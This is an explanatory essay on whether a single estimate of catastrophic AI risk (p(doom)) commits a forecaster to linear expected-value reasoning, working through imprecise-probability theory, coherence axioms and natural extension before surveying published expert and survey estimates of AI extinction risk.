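# Must a single estimate of catastrophic AI risk be a linear expectation? Precise numbers under imprecise probability

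## What a risk number says, and what linear means

People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) often express their view of its dangers as a risk number, also called p(doom). A risk number is a single probability that a person or group states for a catastrophic outcome of AI. For example, in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

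Hubinger named an event (AI kills everyone), a deadline (ten years) and a bound on the probability rather than a point estimate, so 11% and 60% both fit his sentence. He did not address milder outcomes, which other speakers include. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026) points out that "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. It is also not obvious what the number implies for anything else, such as the value of a package of several risks or how much it is worth paying to lower the figure.

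On the orthodox account, a rational person has one exact probability for every event and values every uncertain prospect at its expectation, the average of its possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. Imprecise probability is a family of theories that instead lets a person's opinion be a range or a set of probabilities. Much of the work in both traditions describes opinions through the prices at which a person would buy and sell bets. Expectations are linear, in a sense that takes a few definitions to state, and the dispute is over whether giving exact numbers commits a person to linearity.

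### States, events and gambles

A state is one way the world could turn out, described in all the detail the problem requires. An event is a set of states. Suppose there are three possible states of the world at the end of 2036. In state C, AI has caused a catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity. In state S, the worst AI disaster was smaller but killed at least a thousand people. In state N, neither has happened. The event "AI has caused a disaster of either size" contains C and S.

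The example stops short of extinction because nobody could collect on a bet that everyone will die. Forecasters usually test a prediction by setting a deadline and waiting, which the columnist Tim Harford calls "not wholly satisfactory as a tactic" when the prediction is the death of all humans (Harford (2026), *The problem with P(doom)*). A price for a bet on extinction can still measure opinion, but only as a hypothetical price.

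A gamble is an uncertain reward that assigns each possible state a bounded payoff, which may be negative. An indicator gamble pays 1 if an event happens and 0 otherwise. The table gives three gambles on the three states. The last, *f*, works like an insurance policy.

| Gamble | C | S | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator gamble of C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Indicator gamble of "C or S" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *f* | 10 | 2 | 0 |

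Payoffs are measured in units of utility, and each further unit is usually assumed to be worth as much to the person as the one before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) states this assumption explicitly. Miranda's *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, an introduction to the statistician Peter Walley's standard theory, says that money behaves this way only when the sums are small compared with what the person owns. To make the assumption plausible, Miranda's example gives a game-show contestant, Jack, 50,000 euros before he starts to gamble. The stakes in an AI catastrophe are not small compared with anything, so more depends on the assumption.

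### Buying and selling prices

On the classical account of the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, someone whose degree of belief in a proposition is 0.7 regards 70 cents as a fair price for a contract that pays one euro if the proposition is true. They will buy the contract for less and sell it for more. Likewise, a risk number of exactly 10% for state C is a price of 0.10 for the indicator gamble of C.

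De Finetti required the same price for buying and selling, but later authors allowed two different prices. Wheeler's *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability* gives an example in which a person will pay up to 30 cents for the one-euro contract and will sell it for 70 cents or more. At prices in between, they have no obligation to do either.

A gamble's lower prevision is the highest price below which a person would always buy it, and its upper prevision is the lowest price above which they would always sell it. The definition leaves open what they do at exactly those prices. In Miranda's example, Jack draws a ball from an urn and wins 10,000 euros if it is green, 5,000 if it is red and nothing if it is black. Suppose he knows only that there are no black balls. He can safely pay up to 5,000 euros to play, because he cannot win less. If he is cautious, he will not pay more, since all the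 balls might be red, and he will not sell his unseen prize for less than 10,000, since they might all be green. His lower prevision is therefore 5,000 euros and his upper prevision is 10,000.

Both prices come from one more basic notion, the desirable gamble: a gamble that a person would accept rather than keep the status quo. Whoever buys *f* at price μ ends up with *f* − μ, and whoever sells it at that price ends up with μ − *f*. So, if D is the set of gambles the person finds desirable:

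- lower prevision of *f* = the supremum of the prices μ for which *f* − μ is in D;
- upper prevision of *f* = the infimum of the prices μ for which μ − *f* is in D.

A selling price on an event also sets a buying price on its opposite. Suppose a forecaster would buy the indicator gamble of C for at most 0.05 and sell it for at least 0.20. If they sell it at 0.20, they lose 0.80 in a catastrophe and gain 0.20 otherwise. Paying 0.80 for a contract that pays 1 if there is no catastrophe gives them the same gains and losses, so 0.80 is the most they would pay for that contract.

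Read this way, Hubinger's ">10%" is a buying price somewhere above 0.10. His sentence contains no selling price at all.

### What makes prices linear

When a person's buying and selling prices for a gamble are equal, that shared value is the person's fair price. If they are equal for every gamble, the person has a precise prevision. Precision therefore concerns two prices of the same gamble, while linearity concerns how the prices of different gambles relate to each other. Linearity has two parts, where P(*f*) is the price of a gamble *f*.

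- Additivity: P(*f* + *g*) = P(*f*) + P(*g*). The price of a sum is the sum of the prices.
- Scaling: P(λ*f*) = λP(*f*) for every positive number λ. Prices grow in proportion to the stakes.

Suppose the indicator gamble on C has a price of 0.10 and the one on S has a price of 0.20. Additivity then requires a price of 0.30 for the gamble on "C or S", because it pays the same as holding both of the others. Someone who values the pair at 0.25 violates additivity. Scaling requires a price of 1.00 for ten gambles on C, so someone who values them at only 0.60 violates scaling.

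A linear prevision also cannot give any gamble a price below its worst payoff. Miranda notes that, given this bound, scaling follows from additivity. By additivity, two copies of *f* cost twice as much as one, and three copies of a third of *f* cost as much as *f*. The same reasoning covers every fractional multiple of *f*, and the bound rules out erratic prices at the irrational multiples in between. Prices can scale without being additive, so the two conditions are worth keeping separate.

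Why does this make P an expectation? Any gamble on the three states is a bundle of indicator gambles. The gamble *f* from the table is ten contracts on C plus two on S. Linearity therefore leaves only one possible price:

P(*f*) = 10 × 0.10 + 2 × 0.20 + 0 × 0.70 = 1.40.

The weights 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70 are prices of indicator gambles, and they have to behave like probabilities. None is negative, because an indicator gamble never pays less than 0. They add up to 1 because the three gambles together pay 1 in every state, and the floor, applied to both a sure gain of 1 and a sure loss of 1, fixes the price of a sure 1 at exactly 1. So 1.40 is the expectation of *f* under the probability given by these prices. Miranda states the general result, which also covers infinitely many states, that the prices of the indicator gambles form a probability and every other price is the expectation under it.

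Similarly, if Jack learns that his urn holds five green balls, four red and one black, and that the draw is fair, his two prices become a single price of 0.5 × 10,000 + 0.4 × 5,000 = 7,000 euros.

### Why someone might hold a range

When the evidence is not enough to settle on one probability, a person can instead use a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions that their evidence or judgements leave open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to a committee in which each member has an exact opinion. Suppose every member gives S a probability of 0.20, their probabilities for C range from 0.05 to 0.20, and the remaining probability goes to N. The expectation of *f* then ranges from 0.90 to 2.40. A person who buys *f* only when every member approves has a lower prevision of 0.90, and if they sell on the same terms, their upper prevision is 2.40.

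A credal set holds more information than a list of probability ranges for events. Wheeler shows this with a soup can that may land on its top, its side or its bottom. He constructs two credal sets that give identical ranges for all three outcomes. For a gamble that pays 1 if the can lands on its side and loses 1 if it lands on its top, the upper prevision is 0.45 under one set and 0.35 under the other. Two people could likewise publish the same ranges for every AI outcome and still disagree about the price of a gamble that combines several outcomes. This is why the theory starts from gambles rather than events.

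The simplest reason to give a range instead of a single number is that evidence is scarce. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for a Georgetown University research centre, observes that experts have little empirical evidence on which to assess catastrophic AI risk, so they fall back on best guesses. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called 10% "not unreasonable" in a BBC interview, but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate" (quoted by Harford). A single number hides how little evidence supports it. Suppose one coin has come up heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and another, of unknown bias, has never been tossed. A person who must give one number for the chance of heads will probably say 0.5 for both. With ranges, they can say exactly 0.5 for the first coin and 0 to 1 for the second.

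Defenders of exact probabilities reply that the difference is already there, in how far the next few tosses would move each number. That is true, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it gives no reason to prefer a bet on the tested coin, and many people do have preferences of that sort. The classic case is Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". If they are maximising expected value, the first preference requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the opposite. No single probability fits both. (Some experiments have found the pattern to be rarer than its fame suggests.)

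Exact inputs can also produce a range. Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability of 0.4 to the claim that AI systems far beyond human ability will exist by 2036, and 0.3 to the claim that methods for controlling such systems will fail, but has no view on how the two are connected. The probability that both are true could then be anything from 0 to 0.3. A forecaster who picks 0.12, the product, assumes that the two claims are independent, which nothing in their evidence supports.

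Ranges can mean different things. Miranda separates indeterminacy, where a person has no settled preference between two bets, from incompleteness, where the person may have a sharp opinion but has not managed to work it out or put it into numbers. Hubinger's ">10%" is compatible with either. He may have 15% in mind and prefer to state a safe minimum, or he may have nothing sharper than the bound.

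### Three questions about one number

Suppose now that a forecaster drops the "more than" and says exactly 10%. It is easy to run three questions together at this point.

A forecaster who gives one number for one event has priced a single indicator gamble. Additivity and scaling relate several prices, so to decide whether that number is a linear expectation, we need to work out what conditions a single price can satisfy or violate, and how much it settles about gambles the forecaster never mentioned.

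If a forecaster has a price for every gamble, the same for buying as for selling, those prices are precise, but they need not be linear. As Miranda and Zaffalon (2022) remark in *Nonlinear desirability theory*, specialists typically use "precise prevision" and "linear prevision" interchangeably, although the definitions differ. Whether precise prices must be linear depends on the closure operator, the rule that determines which further gambles a person must accept once they have accepted some. Under the standard rule, anyone who accepts two gambles must also accept their sum, and must accept each of them at any positive multiple of the stakes. Someone who would take a small bet but refuse the same bet at a thousand times the stakes may well want a different rule.

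*Must a decision multiply probability by loss?* A 10% chance of eight billion deaths means 800 million expected deaths, and a safety measure that cuts the chance to 9% would save 80 million lives in expectation. Does a government that accepts the 10% estimate have to rank the measure by that expected saving? The question arises only if somebody means to use the estimate to choose between policies. Harford suspects that people often make forecasts for other reasons, such as small talk, attention or reputation.

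The answers to these questions can differ. One critic might accept the forecaster's 10% but reject the multiplication, while another might accept the multiplication in principle but deny that anyone has an exact 10% to multiply.

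## Why precise prices are linear in the standard theory

Under the standard rule for which gambles a person must accept, precise prices have to be linear. If someone's buying and selling prices agree for every gamble, those prices are an expectation under some probability. The proof is short and relies almost entirely on the axiom that anyone who accepts two gambles must also accept their sum. But the result assumes a precise price for every gamble, and a single risk estimate is the price of only one.

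### From fair prices to accepted gambles

In the lecture slides *Imprecise-Probabilistic Foundations of Statistics*, Martin (2022) defines de Finetti's fair price as the number μ for which a person would accept the bet α(*f* − μ) for every real number α. A positive α means buying, a negative α means selling, and the size of α sets the stakes. De Finetti's only other requirement, as *Uncertainty measures* (2021) states it, is that no finite system of such bets guarantees a loss. Prices that meet this requirement are linear. Because de Finetti assumed that a person's buying and selling prices are always equal, he did not have to consider what happens when a gap between them closes.

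In 1961 the statistician Cedric Smith suggested that the approach could also cover probabilities that are not specified exactly. De Cooman and Quaeghebeur (2009), in *Exchangeability and Sets of Desirable Gambles*, find an early form of the later theory in his discussion of currency exchange. Peter Williams made the idea precise in 1975. He asked only which gambles a person would accept, so someone willing to buy *f* at a given price no longer had to be willing to sell it at that price. According to Zaffalon and Miranda (2015), in *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences*, Williams's work went largely unnoticed until Walley built his own theory on it. The two theories are essentially the same, except that Walley added a condition that matters only when there are infinitely many states.

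### The four axioms

In the Williams–Walley theory, a person's set D of desirable gambles is coherent if it satisfies four axioms.

- Accept partial gains: D contains every gamble that never loses and that gains in at least one state.
- Exclude the status quo: D does not contain the gamble that pays 0 in every state.
- Additivity: if *f* and *g* are in D, so is *f* + *g*.
- Positive scaling: if *f* is in D, so is λ*f* for every positive number λ.

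Together with the other axioms, excluding the status quo rules out any gamble that never gains and sometimes loses. Suppose a person accepts such a gamble *f*. Then −*f* is a partial gain, so they accept that as well, and by additivity they accept the sum of the two, which is 0 in every state. This sum is the status quo, which the axioms exclude, so no coherent set contains *f*. In his book, however, Walley used a version of desirability that includes the status quo.

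Additivity and scaling both come from the assumption that payoffs are in units of utility. If a forecaster would buy a contract on C (the catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity) for 0.04 and a contract on S (the smaller disaster) for 0.15, by additivity they must also be willing to buy both for 0.19. Defenders of additivity argue that people who reject it can be led into a sure loss.

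Zaffalon and Miranda compare the scheme to logic. The gambles a person has accepted are like premises, and partial gains are like tautologies, which everyone must accept. A deduction consists of multiplying gambles by positive numbers and adding them up, so the standard closure operator returns every sum of positive multiples of the accepted gambles and the partial gains. If the result contains the status quo, the premises were inconsistent.

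The axioms can also be pictured when there are only two states, catastrophe and no catastrophe. Draw each gamble as a point (*x*, *y*), where *x* is its payoff in a catastrophe and *y* its payoff otherwise. A forecaster who would buy a contract on catastrophe for up to 0.05 and sell it for 0.20 or more accepts the points where both 0.05*x* + 0.95*y* and 0.20*x* + 0.80*y* are positive. These points form a wedge with its tip at the status quo, (0, 0), and the wedge widens as the two prices approach each other. When both prices reach 0.10, the wedge becomes the half-plane where 0.10*x* + 0.90*y* is positive, and the forecaster judges every gamble by its expectation.

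### From accepted gambles to prices

The lower and upper previsions of *f*, L(*f*) and U(*f*), are the buying and selling prices obtained from D as before. Selling *f* for μ has the same effect as buying −*f* for −μ, so U(*f*) = −L(−*f*).

Both prices lie between the worst and best payoffs of *f*. Anyone who buys *f* for less than its worst payoff gains in every state, and so does anyone who sells it for more than its best. L(*f*) also cannot exceed U(*f*), because a person who would buy a contract for 0.30 and sell it for 0.20 would, by additivity, accept both trades together and lose 0.10 in every state.

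What about the buying price of a pair? Take any price μ below L(*f*) and any price ν below L(*g*). The person accepts *f* − μ and *g* − ν, so by additivity they accept the sum, (*f* + *g*) − (μ + ν). They would therefore buy the pair for μ + ν. Since μ and ν can be as close as one likes to L(*f*) and L(*g*),

L(*f* + *g*) ≥ L(*f*) + L(*g*).

A pair of gambles can be worth strictly more to a buyer than the two gambles priced separately, which mathematicians call superadditivity. In the earlier committee example, every member gives S a probability of 0.20, but their probabilities for C run from 0.05 to 0.20, so their probabilities for N (no disaster) run from 0.60 to 0.75. A buyer who needs every member's approval will pay up to 0.05 for a contract on C and 0.60 for a contract on N, or 0.65 in total. Together, the two contracts pay 1 unless S happens. The members' disagreements about C and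 N cancel out, so they all give the pair a probability of exactly 0.80 of paying, and the buyer will pay up to 0.80 for it.

The opposite holds for selling prices. A person who would sell *f* for 1 and *g* for 2 must be willing to sell both for 3, and might accept less for the pair, so U(*f* + *g*) ≤ U(*f*) + U(*g*).

### The proof

Now suppose that L(*f*) = U(*f*) for every gamble, and call the common price P(*f*).

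1. Superadditivity gives P(*f* + *g*) ≥ P(*f*) + P(*g*).
2. Because U(*f*) = −L(−*f*), and the two prices are equal, P(−*f*) = −P(*f*).
3. Superadditivity also holds for the gambles −*f* and −*g*, so P(−*f* − *g*) ≥ P(−*f*) + P(−*g*). By step 2, this means −P(*f* + *g*) ≥ −P(*f*) − P(*g*). Removing the minus signs reverses the inequality: P(*f* + *g*) ≤ P(*f*) + P(*g*).
4. Steps 1 and 3 together give P(*f* + *g*) = P(*f*) + P(*g*).

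A bundle's buying price can be higher than the sum of its parts' buying prices but not lower, and its selling price can be lower than the sum of their selling prices but not higher. When buying and selling prices are equal, the bundle's price must therefore equal the sum of its parts' prices. Suppose a forecaster has exact prices of 0.10 for C and 0.20 for S. If they price "C or S" at 0.25, they would refuse to buy the pair for 0.29 but would buy its parts separately for that total. If they price it at 0.35, they would refuse to sell the pair for 0.31 but would sell its parts separately for that total.

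None of these steps used positive scaling. As explained earlier, additivity already gives P(*qf*) = *q*P(*f*) for every positive fraction *q*. Any other positive number λ has fractions *q* arbitrarily close to it. By additivity, P(λ*f*) − P(*qf*) is the price of (λ − *q*)*f*. That price lies between the worst and best payoffs of (λ − *q*)*f*, so its size is at most |λ − *q*| times the largest absolute payoff of *f*. As *q* approaches λ, the difference goes to zero, so P(λ*f*) = λP(*f*).

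Suppose someone has exact prices for all gambles, and would take a small bet but refuse the same bet at a thousand times the stakes. They cannot reject only the scaling axiom and keep the other three, because one of those is additivity, which commits anyone who accepts a bet to accepting it added to itself a thousand times. A theory with precise but nonlinear prices therefore has to give up additivity.

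A person can have precise prices and still be undecided about some bets. Zaffalon and Miranda describe two people betting on a fair coin. One accepts a gamble only if its payoffs for heads and tails add up to more than 0. The other accepts all of those gambles and also bets on tails at exactly even odds. Both assign the same price to every gamble, including 0.5 for a contract on heads, and they differ only over bets at exactly the fair price. De Cooman and Quaeghebeur note that prices are linear whenever a person would accept either *f* or −*f* for every gamble *f* other than the status quo. The first bettor shows that this condition isn't necessary, since that person's prices are linear even though they accept neither side of an even-odds bet. Similarly, a forecaster can have a probability of exactly 10% and still decline a bet at that price.

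### When only a few gambles have prices

The theorem assumes that every gamble has a price and that all the prices are derived from one coherent set. If only some gambles are priced, the prices can fail to be linear even when each gamble's buying and selling prices are equal. Miranda gives an example with five states and four gambles, each with a buying and selling price of 0.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
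|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *g*₁ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| *g*₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| *g*₃ | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| *g*₄ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *g*₁ + *g*₂ − *g*₃ − *g*₄ | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Someone who buys *g*₁ and *g*₂ and sells *g*₃ and *g*₄, all for 0, loses 1 in every state. Yet the four prices pass both Walley's coherence test for buying prices and the corresponding test for selling prices. The test for buying prices combines any number of purchases with sales of a single gamble, and the test for selling prices combines any number of sales with purchases of a single gamble. The loss appears only when someone buys two different gambles and sells two others. If all four prices came from one coherent set, additivity would already have ruled them out.

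A single risk estimate is a list with only one price. Suppose a forecaster gives probability *p*, between 0 and 1, to an event that might or might not happen. A linear prevision can always match this estimate by putting probability *p* on one state in which the event happens and 1 − *p* on one state in which it does not. Usually many other linear previsions match it too, because *p* can be divided among several states in which the event happens, and 1 − *p* among several in which it does not. A single estimate is therefore always consistent with linearity, but it doesn't establish that the forecaster's prices are linear, since the forecaster may have no exact prices for anything else, or may have nonlinear ones.

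How much does the number leave open? Suppose a forecaster puts the total probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment (humanity survives but loses control of its future) at exactly 0.1, and says nothing about how that 0.1 divides between the two. Suppose also that extinction counts as a loss of 100, disempowerment as a loss of 20, and anything else as no loss. If extinction has probability *e*, disempowerment has probability 0.1 − *e*, and the expected loss is

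100*e* + 20(0.1 − *e*) = 2 + 80*e*.

Since *e* can be anything from 0 to 0.1, the expected loss can be anything from 2 to 10. Two forecasters could both say "10%" and have expected losses that differ by a factor of five. The losses of 100 and 20 are illustrative, but any two unequal losses would leave a range.

### Natural extension

The range from 2 to 10 can also be found without mentioning probability distributions. A hypothetical policy pays 100 after extinction, 20 after disempowerment and 0 otherwise. The forecaster will buy or sell contracts that pay 1 after either outcome, at 0.1 each. Twenty contracts cost 2 and pay 20 after either outcome. The policy never pays less than these twenty contracts, so a forecaster who would buy them for 2 should also buy the policy for 2. A hundred contracts sell for 10 and pay 100 after either outcome. The policy never pays more than these hundred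 contracts, so the forecaster should be willing to sell it for 10. These bounds cannot be tighter, because the policy is worth exactly 2 if the whole 0.1 probability is on disempowerment and exactly 10 if it is all on extinction.

This procedure is natural extension. It works out what a person's stated prices imply for gambles they have not priced, using only the axioms. In general, suppose someone has given buying prices for gambles *g*₁, *g*₂ and so on. They should be willing to pay μ for a new gamble *f* if there are multiples λ₁, λ₂ and so on, none of them negative, for which

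*f* − μ ≥ λ₁(*g*₁ − L(*g*₁)) + λ₂(*g*₂ − L(*g*₂)) + …

in every state. The right-hand side is a combination of purchases they are already willing to make, or all but willing, and the left-hand side is at least as good. The natural extension of *f* is the highest price that can be justified in this way.

Miranda works this out for Jack, the game-show contestant, who this time has not ruled out black balls. He will pay up to 5,000 euros for his original prize and up to 4,000 for a second prize, which depends on the same draw and pays nothing for green, 5,000 for red and 9,000 for black. The host then offers a third prize worth 2,000 for green, 3,000 for red and 4,000 for black. If Jack had not already stated those prices, he would be committed to paying only 2,000, the least he could win. But he would buy a fifth of the second prize for 800, and would then lose 800 on green, gain 200 on red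 and gain 1,000 on black. Paying 2,800 for the third prize gives him the same results on green and red and a better one on black. He should therefore pay 2,800, and his stated prices do not commit him to more.

Natural extension can also correct prices that a person has not thought through. Jack says he will not sell the second prize for less than 6,000. But selling it for 5,000 leaves him at least as well off in every state as buying the original prize for 5,000, which he has already agreed to do. So natural extension lowers his selling price to 5,000. It cannot correct prices that guarantee a loss, because the formula then gives an infinite buying price for every gamble, much as a contradiction in logic implies every statement.

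An equivalent method uses probabilities. It takes the lowest value that any linear prevision compatible with the stated prices gives to *f*. The formula 2 + 80*e* produced its lower bound this way, and taking the highest value gives the upper bound. De Cooman and Quaeghebeur prove a matching result for sets of gambles. If some coherent set contains every gamble a person has accepted, there is a smallest such set, and natural extension finds it.

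So natural extension adds no judgements beyond those the forecaster has made. If the forecaster in the example wants a narrower range, they have to add a judgement. If they judge extinction to be at least as likely as disempowerment, then *e* is at least 0.05 and the expected loss is between 6 and 10. If they instead give extinction a probability of exactly 0.03, the expected loss is exactly 4.4. A forecaster who goes straight from "10%" to an expected loss of 6 has assumed, knowingly or not, that the two outcomes are equally likely.

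### Exact on some gambles, imprecise on others

The forecaster who says only "10%" has exact prices for some gambles. If a fund pays 50 after either extinction or disempowerment and nothing otherwise, its price is 5, however the 10% divides between the two. Any other gamble that pays the same amount after extinction as after disempowerment also has an exact price. The remaining gambles on the three outcomes have only a range of prices.

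Derr and Williamson (2023), in *Systems of Precision*, study which gambles have exact prices when a person's prices are imprecise in general. They prove that these gambles always form a linear space, which means that all sums and multiples of exactly priced gambles also have exact prices. Their proof squeezes the price of a sum from both sides. If *f* and *g* both have exact prices, then

L(*f*) + L(*g*) ≤ L(*f* + *g*) ≤ U(*f* + *g*) ≤ U(*f*) + U(*g*) = L(*f*) + L(*g*).

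The two ends are equal, so everything in between is equal too. The pair has an exact price, and it is the sum of the prices of its parts. This is stronger than the theorem about fully precise prices, since it does not matter how vague the person is about everything else. Under the standard axioms, a forecaster who gives exact probabilities for two events that cannot both happen has also given an exact probability that one of them happens. (In an earlier conference paper, *The Set Structure of Precision* (2023), Derr and Williamson had conjectured only that the exactly priced gambles form a closed convex set.)

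Scaling didn't have to be assumed separately when every gamble had an exact price, but here it does. Without it, a forecaster could price a whole contract on C at exactly 0.10 and still have a gap between buying and selling prices for half a contract. Derr and Williamson remark that all rational multiples of an exactly priced gamble would keep exact prices even without scaling, but this seems to be a mistake, since additivity guarantees this only for whole-number multiples.

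For events, the picture is less tidy. If an event has an exact probability, so does its opposite, and if two events that exclude each other have exact probabilities, so does "one or the other". But two events can both have exact probabilities while their conjunction has none. Derr and Williamson illustrate this with four states, which can be read as the four ways in which two claims, X and Y, can be true or false. X has a probability of exactly 0.5 and Y of exactly 0.2. Natural extension then gives these bounds:

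| Event | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Y | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| X and Y | 0 | 0.2 |
| X or Y (or both) | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Exactly one of X and Y | 0.3 | 0.7 |

A simpler method bounds each event's price using the exactly priced events that it contains and those that contain it. Derr and Williamson show that this never gives tighter bounds than natural extension and can give much looser ones. The only exactly priced event contained in "exactly one of X and Y" is the impossible event, and the only one that contains it is the certain event, so the simpler method gives a useless range of 0 to 1. Natural extension gives a tighter bound here because it can combine several contracts. Suppose someone buys a contract on X and sells one on Y, for a net price of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The combination pays 1 if only X is true, loses 1 if only Y is true, and otherwise pays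 nothing. A contract on "exactly one" never pays less than that, so it must be worth at least 0.3.

The forecaster discussed earlier gave a probability of 0.4 to AI systems far beyond human ability and 0.3 to a failure to control them, which left the probability of both between 0 and 0.3. This imprecision comes entirely from how the two claims are connected. Derr and Williamson show that in such cases the upper probability of both claims is the exact probability of one multiplied by the upper probability of the other given the first, which here is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3. To narrow the range, the forecaster needs an opinion about how likely control is to fail if such systems exist. Giving the two separate probabilities to more decimal places would not help much.

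A longer list of exact numbers can also be inconsistent in ways that are hard to see. Suppose a forecaster considers three AI companies, and for each pair gives a probability of 0.9 that exactly one of the two will suffer a serious security breach next year. Any two of these numbers are consistent, but all three together are not. Each company either has a breach or does not, so at least two of the three must have the same outcome, and at most two of the forecaster's three claims can be true. Three contracts that each pay 1 if one of the claims is true therefore never pay more than 2 in total, yet the forecaster values them at 2.7. If the forecaster keeps the first two numbers, natural extension requires the third to be between 0 and 0.2.

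The mathematicians Alfred Horn and Alfred Tarski found a general test for such lists, which Derr and Williamson restate. A list passes if, for any two collections A and B of its events, with repeats allowed, the probabilities in A add up to at least as much as those in B whenever at least as many events from A as from B happen in every state. The list in the example fails because at most two of the three claims can be true together, so counting the certain event twice always gives at least as many events, but its probabilities add up to 2 and the claims' add up to 2.7. Derr and Williamson prove that passing this test is equivalent to coherence in Walley's sense, and that a list that passes can always be extended to a probability for every event. A forecaster's single estimate of 10% always passes.

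## What forecasters report when asked for one number

Most published estimates of catastrophic AI risk are lower bounds, ranges, or figures that hold only under a condition, and people drop much of this detail when they repeat them. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's ">10% within the next decade" correctly, but then describes it as "a one in ten chance" and later moves the deadline to 2030, six years too early. According to Common Dreams, Hubinger also said that "the risk from present models is low", so his estimate is mainly about systems that do not exist yet.

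### Estimates by individuals

Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Like Hubinger's figure, this is a lower bound, so it is compatible even with the 99.99% that Axios attributes to the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy.

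Other people give ranges. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said 10% to 25% for a catastrophic outcome, and in August 2026 Hinton said 10% to 20%. It is hard to tell whether such a range is a credal set or a rough way of stating one number. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, gives no number but says that AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. This is still a judgement about gambles, because it means he would rather hold a contract that pays out on a nuclear holocaust than one that pays the same amount on AI doom.

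Klainerman (2026) reports two higher estimates in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, with no deadline. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If Williams thinks there is an even chance of regulation or a slowdown, his overall probability could be anything from 35% to 85%, depending on how likely he thinks extinction is with those measures in place.

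Forecasters can also leave the conditions on their estimates unstated. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) distinguishes the probability of extinction this century from the probability of extinction once AI can do every economically valuable task better than humans. A person who doubts that such AI will arrive by 2100 could give 2% for the first and 40% for the second.

### Surveys and panels

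In a survey, many people at least answer the same question. For the largest, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, all of whom had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. A year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had run a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events, spent months trying to persuade each other. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss the tournament's results in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay published in AI as Normal Technology.

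The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the latest risk figures, from May and June 2026. Two other recent polls covered smaller and less typical groups. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* (2026) gives the answers of 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives those of an audience at Harvard University.

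| Respondents | Event | Median answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | AI as Normal Technology |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% | AI as Normal Technology |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, no deadline | 5% | Grace and colleagues |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% | *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* |
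| Expert panel, mid-2026 | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people by 2100, if AI progress to 2030 is slow | 2% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Expert panel, mid-2026 | The same, if AI progress to 2030 is rapid | 10% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Harvard audience, before the event | Nearly the same as for the AI researchers | Between 40% and 60% | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |

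The summit's organisers warn that their respondents had probably already concluded that these risks deserve attention. Even so, half of the answers fell outside 14% to 50%. The question did not name AI as the cause, and one respondent had nuclear war in mind. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. One commenter on the results gave AI takeover within ten years a probability of about 35%, and mostly agreed with an estimate that a takeover would lead to extinction about a quarter of the time. That implies about 9% for extinction, so this person could answer "35%" or "9%" to what many people would hear as the same question.

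The expert panel's figures also depend heavily on the deadline. With rapid progress, the median expert gives an AI catastrophe on this scale a probability of 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. With slow progress, the figures are 0.08%, 1% and 2%. To combine the scenarios, a forecaster has to say how likely each is. *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel, gives average probabilities of 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress, although a commenter argues that it misreports the responses. A forecaster who held all of these opinions, and who put the risk by 2100 under moderate progress between 2% and 10%, would have an overall risk by 2100 of between about 4% and 8%. No panellist need hold that view, because the medians and averages summarise different people's answers.

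The size of the disaster matters even more. The same experts give a 62% probability to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, while superforecasters give 70% and the public 35%. Axios charts another expert survey, by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, in which the estimated chance of "catastrophic harm" between 2025 and 2030 ranges from 12.8% for false information to 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities. Those numbers would be astonishing for the death of a tenth of humanity, so the respondents presumably had something smaller in mind.

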